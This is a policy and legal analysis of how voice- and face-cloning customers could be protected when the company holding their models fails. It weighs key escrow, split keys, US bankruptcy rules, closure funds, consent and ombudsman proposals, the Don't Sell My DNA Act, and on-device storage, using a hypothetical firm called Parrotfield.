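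Under the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines of July 2026, the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with them, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). But when an organisation processes data on somebody else's behalf, the test applies from the other party's position, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*. An agent who kept key shares on Parrotfield's instructions would probably have to treat them as personal data, since Parrotfield knows whose they are.

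World is only an analogy for Parrotfield because it recognises people rather than imitating them. Comparing two codes takes one simple sum of products, whereas generating a sentence of speech takes a vast number of multiplications with more complicated steps between them, and the parties would have to exchange data repeatedly. A commercial service probably could not generate live speech this way, so Parrotfield would have to rebuild Anna's key whenever she used her avatar.

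### The case for key escrow

The argument for escrow assumes that a company should not be the only one able to open its customers' models, because thieves may break in, a stranger may buy the business, or the company may close with the files still on a server. The incidents covered earlier, from Mercor to Lovo, support that assumption, but the rest of the argument is easier to dispute.

The proposal assumes that an agent is safer than the company. Critics can answer that an agent serving a hundred cloning companies would be the best target in the industry. This objection is serious if the agent holds whole keys, and more serious if it holds copies of the models. It is weaker if the keys are split, since a thief who stole the agent's database would still need to steal from Parrotfield or the customers. That protection depends on keeping the agent's systems separate from Parrotfield's. If both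 rent space from the same cloud provider and one stolen password opens both accounts, the thief needs to break in only once.

The argument also depends on the assumption that locking a model protects it. Even with escrow, Parrotfield has to decrypt a model to use it, so an intruder on the generating server could still copy the models in use during a break-in, though dormant ones would stay locked. A buyer who kept the service running would also see active customers' models but could not open the others.

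Lowenstein Sandler's *Source Code Escrow Agreements Are Reaching for the Cloud* warns that escrow for hosted software can be expensive and that the two sides negotiate over who pays. Storing shares costs almost nothing, but the agent needs staff who can check that a caller who has lost her phone really is Anna. If an agent charged $50,000 a year, Parrotfield would pay $1 per customer, out of subscriptions of $240. A memorial service with 500 families would pay $100 per family, and might well go without escrow.

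A shared agent for the whole industry would spread the cost, but it would again create a tempting target for attackers. Split keys look worthwhile for a company of Parrotfield's size, mainly because of the dormant accounts, provided the arrangement still works in bankruptcy.

### Clauses triggered by insolvency

Customers would need escrow most when a company goes bankrupt, which is also when American law is most likely to interfere. Traditional software escrow contracts list a bankruptcy filing among the events that release the code. The Bankruptcy Code makes many such clauses, known as ipso facto clauses, unenforceable.

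Under section 365(e)(1) of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code, once a company has filed for bankruptcy, nobody can end or change its contracts, or its rights under them, solely because of a clause triggered by insolvency, the filing or the appointment of a trustee. Section 541(c)(1) does much the same for property, in language that Gibbons' *Limited Liability Company Interests as Property of a Debtor's Estate* (2015) calls "strikingly similar". If Parrotfield's terms made all models the customers' property on the day it files, the models would enter the estate anyway. If the terms ended its right to use Anna's voice on that day, Parrotfield could ignore the clause while the case lasted.

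Congress made these rules because a company cannot recover if every supplier and licensor leaves at the first sign of trouble. That reason is weaker for a company that is closing for good, but the rules apply to it too.

The bankruptcy filing pauses attempts to take control of estate property, so a cautious agent might refuse to release anything without the judge's permission. Section 542(e), reproduced by PolicyRisk, also lets a court order a person who holds recorded information about the bankrupt company's property to give it to the trustee. A trustee who obtained the agent's key shares could combine them with Parrotfield's and open every model, so splitting the keys would protect the models from thieves but not from a trustee who wanted to sell them.

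Lawyers can reduce these risks by drafting the agreement differently.

**The customer should be the owner from the start.** *Bankruptcy Estate* explains that state law generally decides what a company owned before it filed for bankruptcy. If Anna owns her recordings, her key and the agent's share of it from the day she signs up, and Parrotfield has only a licence, the filing takes nothing away from Parrotfield. The agent should hold the share for her under a separate contract, so that a bankruptcy trustee has a weaker claim to it.

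**An escrow agreement could use a release trigger other than bankruptcy.** Section 365(e)(1) of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code covers clauses that depend on the company's finances or the bankruptcy itself. A release after the service has been down for 30 days depends on neither. A release after an unpaid hosting bill is riskier, because a judge could decide that it depends on the company's finances.

One proposal is to rely on section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets a business that licenses intellectual property from a company keep its rights when the company goes bankrupt and cancels the contract. The rule also covers supplementary agreements, and VITA's *Bankruptcy of supplier*, a purchasing guide for Virginia's state agencies, treats technology escrow as one of these. Finnegan, a law firm, warns that the licensee keeps only the rights it had at the time of the bankruptcy filing and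 loses maintenance and support. An employer that licensed Parrotfield's generator could use this rule, but an ordinary subscriber probably could not, because she bought a service and the Code's list of intellectual property does not include likenesses.

Section 365 has another limit that could help customers of memorial services. It applies only to "executory" contracts, which are generally those where both sides still have something to do. A daughter who paid once for permanent storage of her father's voice owes nothing more, so her contract may fall outside the section. This argument is unreliable because the definition is contested. *A New Approach to Executory Contracts* recounts that an expert group advised dropping the requirement, but the reform commission that had appointed the group voted to keep it.

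A closure fund is easier to protect. If Parrotfield pays a dollar a month per customer into a trust for the customers' benefit from its first day in business, its other creditors should not be able to claim the money. A fund created in the month before a bankruptcy filing is open to challenge, because the bankruptcy trustee can undo some late transfers that favour one group of creditors.

### A patient who speaks through a stored voice

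These remedies are all hardest to apply when a customer needs the company's copy of their voice model in order to speak. Suppose Tomas, who has motor neurone disease, recorded his voice with Parrotfield four years ago and can no longer talk. His tablet sends the sentences he types to Parrotfield's servers, which return them as speech in his voice.

Parrotfield files for Chapter 7. The trustee has no general duty to keep the service running, and has 60 days to take over Tomas's contract before the law treats it as rejected, unless the judge allows longer. Rejection counts as a breach, which entitles Tomas to file a claim for money alongside the other creditors but does not give him his voice model.

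Immediate deletion would protect Tomas from a buyer who misused his voice, but it would also take the voice away from him. Although he could still communicate with a stock voice, he and his family banked his own because a stock one was not good enough, and he cannot record it again.

Key escrow alone does nothing for the user. He and the escrow agent could rebuild his key, but the cloud provider might already have deleted the file it opens. A closure fund would keep the servers running for perhaps three months. A deposited copy would help most if it included his source recordings, which would work with any cloning tool. His embedding or per-person weights would be useless without Parrotfield's generator.

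The simplest solution needs no escrow agent. Parrotfield could send every customer their source recordings at sign-up, in full quality, and let them name a relative to receive a second copy. If Parrotfield then deleted its own files, Tomas could restore within days anything he lost. A carer or burglar could use the copies at home to clone his voice, but that theft would affect only one customer, rather than the 50,000 whose voices Parrotfield holds.

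A company could apply one rule to every customer, which is to lock the model, return the recordings, and wait for confirmation before deleting anything. It would then not need to sort patients from other customers. A list of people who have banked their voices because of illness is health data, which needs its own protection, and some patients would not want to be on it. Some customers will never reply, often because they have died. For them, a judge or regulator would have to set a deadline, and some families will miss it.

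Deletion and continuity therefore conflict much less than they seem to if the company returned the recordings while it still had staff. If it did not, Tomas's interest in keeping the voice should outweigh the general case for fast deletion, because his loss would be certain and permanent, while keeping a locked copy for a few more months would add only a small risk.

### How the other proposals compare

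Most published proposals would change bankruptcy law and do not involve an escrow agent. The table compares them with escrow across four events. Its entries are inferences from how each proposal works, and none of the proposals has been tried on voice or face models.

| Proposal | Theft | Sale of the company's shares | Sale of the models in bankruptcy | Closure with no buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
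| Split keys | Protects unused models | Protects unused models | Helps, unless the trustee gets the agent's shares | Keeps abandoned files unreadable |
| Copy held for the customer | Adds a target | Lets the customer leave | Lets the customer leave | Saves the voice |
| Closure fund | No help | No help | Little help | Pays for notice and deletion |
| Fresh consent before any transfer | No help | Helps only if it covers a change of owner | Helps | No help |
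| Mandatory ombudsman | No help | No help | Gives the judge advice | No help |
| DNA bill extended to voices | No help | No help | Helps | Helps in Chapter 11 only |
| Storage on the user's device | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps if the software still runs |

#### Fresh consent

Requiring each person to agree before their model changes hands is the most direct protection, but buyers dislike it because it can make the purchase less valuable. When the bookseller Borders went bankrupt in 2011, the consumer privacy ombudsman suggested that Barnes & Noble get customers' opt-in consent before certain data was transferred. Barnes & Noble replied that customers would simply not answer and that the condition "would destroy the value of the transaction", according to *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy*, a student note in the Harvard Law Review. As an alternative, the ombudsman suggested that Barnes & Noble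 follow Borders's old privacy policy for Borders's customers. Barnes & Noble objected that it would have to run two policies at once, and that many people were customers of both shops.

Barnes & Noble was probably right that few people would answer. If a tenth of Parrotfield's customers replied, a buyer would get 5,000 models. But silence should not have the same consequence for a working copy of somebody's face as for a mailing list. A low reply rate makes the data worth less to the buyer and so lowers what creditors receive, but that is not a reason to assume that people agreed. The two-policies objection is also weaker for voice models, because a buyer can attach one rule to each model far more easily than to every old book purchase.

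#### A stronger ombudsman

A company can avoid an ombudsman by having a loose privacy policy, so the Harvard note proposes appointing one by default whenever customer data are for sale. It also reports that the present system achieves little. Ombudsmen often copy from earlier reports, and one reused parts of a report on Chrysler for General Motors about a month later. The seven most frequently appointed people handle about two-thirds of the cases. They depend on being chosen again, which gives them a reason to charge low fees and raise few objections.

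The cost is modest. In the dataset the note cites, which covers appointments between 2005 and mid-2020, the median fee was about $13,900 and the median time worked was roughly 30 hours. Good reports cost more. The ombudsman for the cryptocurrency lender Celsius, whose report the note praises as tailored to the case, charged about $127,000. If Parrotfield's models sold for $100,000, the median fee would be 14% of the price, and a Celsius-style review would cost more than the sale raised. If they sold for $1.2 million, the median fee would be about 1%.

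The note recommends several further changes:

- Ombudsmen could monitor new cases and ask for their own appointment, without waiting for the US Trustee or the judge.
- Judges would adopt a strong presumption in favour of the ombudsman's conditions.
- Ombudsmen could audit buyers after the sale.
- The FTC and the states would enforce privacy law in bankruptcy more often.

The audits look the most valuable, because nobody routinely checks whether a buyer keeps its promises. An audit would address the fear that the buyer of Character.AI's chats might resell them in two years. The presumption might change less than it seems to, because Judge Walsh gave detailed reasons in the 23andMe case for not requiring the separate consent that the ombudsman preferred, and those reasons could have overcome a presumption too. Letting ombudsmen seek their own appointment creates a conflict of interest, since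 they would be asking for paid work.

The note also argues that ombudsmen conflict with bankruptcy's aim of giving debtors a fresh start. That may be true of a company that hopes to survive, but an avatar firm in liquidation is not starting again, and only its creditors and customers will bear the consequences of the sale.

#### The Don't Sell My DNA Act

The bill that comes closest to what voice models need covers only genes. After 23andMe's bankruptcy, Senators Cornyn, Klobuchar and Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *Don't Sell My DNA Act* (2025), which would change the Bankruptcy Code in four ways:

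- Genetic information would join the list of personally identifiable information.
- A judge could not approve its use, sale or lease unless "all affected persons, including non-parties" had consented in writing after the filing.
- Each person would have to receive actual written notice beforehand.
- The company or trustee would have to delete whatever genetic information the estate did not sell.

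The bill's best idea is the timing of consent. A merger clause accepted years earlier would no longer count, and people would decide whether to consent once the buyer could be named. The term "non-parties" would also suit voices, because it covers people who never had an account, such as an employee whose employer ordered an avatar of them.

*Don't Sell My DNA Act* (2026), a summary from the office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, a sponsor of the matching House bill, argues that the Bankruptcy Code's current definition of personally identifiable information leaves out DNA, even though DNA can identify a person on its own. Judge Walsh thought 23andMe's electronic records met the definition anyway, so a similar change would do more for voices, because no court has decided whether they meet it.

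However, copying the bill's text for voice models would leave gaps. The bill adds genetic information to the part of the definition that covers only what individuals provide for household purposes, so an avatar made for work would fall outside it. A company could also argue that it computed the embedding itself and that nobody "provided" it. The deletion duty would sit in Chapter 11 of the Code, so it would not apply to a Chapter 7 liquidation like Lovo's, where models are most likely to be abandoned. The consent rule covers a sale of the data, so a buyer could probably still take over the company itself through a Chapter 11 plan without consent.

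The bill's drafting also needs work. Read literally, it would let one person who never replied block a sale of everybody's data, although a judge would probably let the company sell the data of those who agreed. Its rule invalidating any "use" without prior notice could interrupt Tomas's speech, so a version for voices should exempt the service the customer already receives. The bill also refers to deletion methods "proscribed" (forbidden) by the court, presumably a mistake for "prescribed".

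Glorioso (2025) points out in *23andMe Sparks Lawmaker Race to Protect Genetic Data in Bankruptcy* that notifying every person would add expense, and that the bill could make 23andMe's sale the only one of its kind. Notice would cost little for a company with 50,000 email addresses, but reaching people whose likeness somebody else uploaded would be much harder.

PolicySoup's *Don't Sell My DNA Act* listed the House bill as still in committee in June 2026, and PolicyRisk's *Don't Sell My DNA Act* listed the Senate bill as only introduced in August. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in January 2027.

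State legislators have also concentrated on genetic data. Inside Privacy's *Multiple States Enact Genetic Privacy Legislation in a Busy Start to 2025* (2025) describes several new laws, including the Texas Genomic Act of 2025, one of a group of measures aimed at foreign adversaries. No state appears to have passed a law in 2025 or 2026 on what happens to voice or face models when the company holding them fails. Such a law could start with a duty to return the recordings and a deadline for deletion, which would bind a company before bankruptcy.

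#### Storage on the user's own device

If Anna's phone stored her voice model and generated the speech, Parrotfield's database would hold only her email address and payment record, so the company could not lose or sell the model. A thief who wanted 50,000 voices would have to break into 50,000 phones.

This already works for speech. ZONOS3-Mini runs on a Pixel 9, and since 2023 Apple's Personal Voice has let people at risk of losing their speech create a synthetic version of their own voice on an iPhone. Tomas could have used Personal Voice without depending on Parrotfield's survival. He would still depend on Apple to keep supporting the feature, but Apple is more dependable than a start-up.

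Local storage requires more work from the customer. Anna could lose her phone and the only copy of her model with it, so she needs an encrypted backup and somewhere to keep the key. Splitting that key between her, a relative and an escrow agent is a better use of escrow than splitting keys for models on Parrotfield's servers, because Parrotfield never has to decrypt anything.

Parrotfield would have its own objections to keeping models on customers' phones. It would have to put its generator there too, where competitors could study it, and it could no longer cap an account's output or block abusive scripts. High-quality video still needs more computing power than most phones have. If an employer wants one presenter's avatar on 20 colleagues' computers, the model also cannot stay on the presenter's phone.

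Parrotfield could move voice models to customers' devices now and keep face models on its servers, with split keys, until phones can handle them. The company would lose the option of selling its customers' voices. That loss to its investors and lenders is probably the main reason a cloning company would not do this unless a law required it or its customers demanded it.
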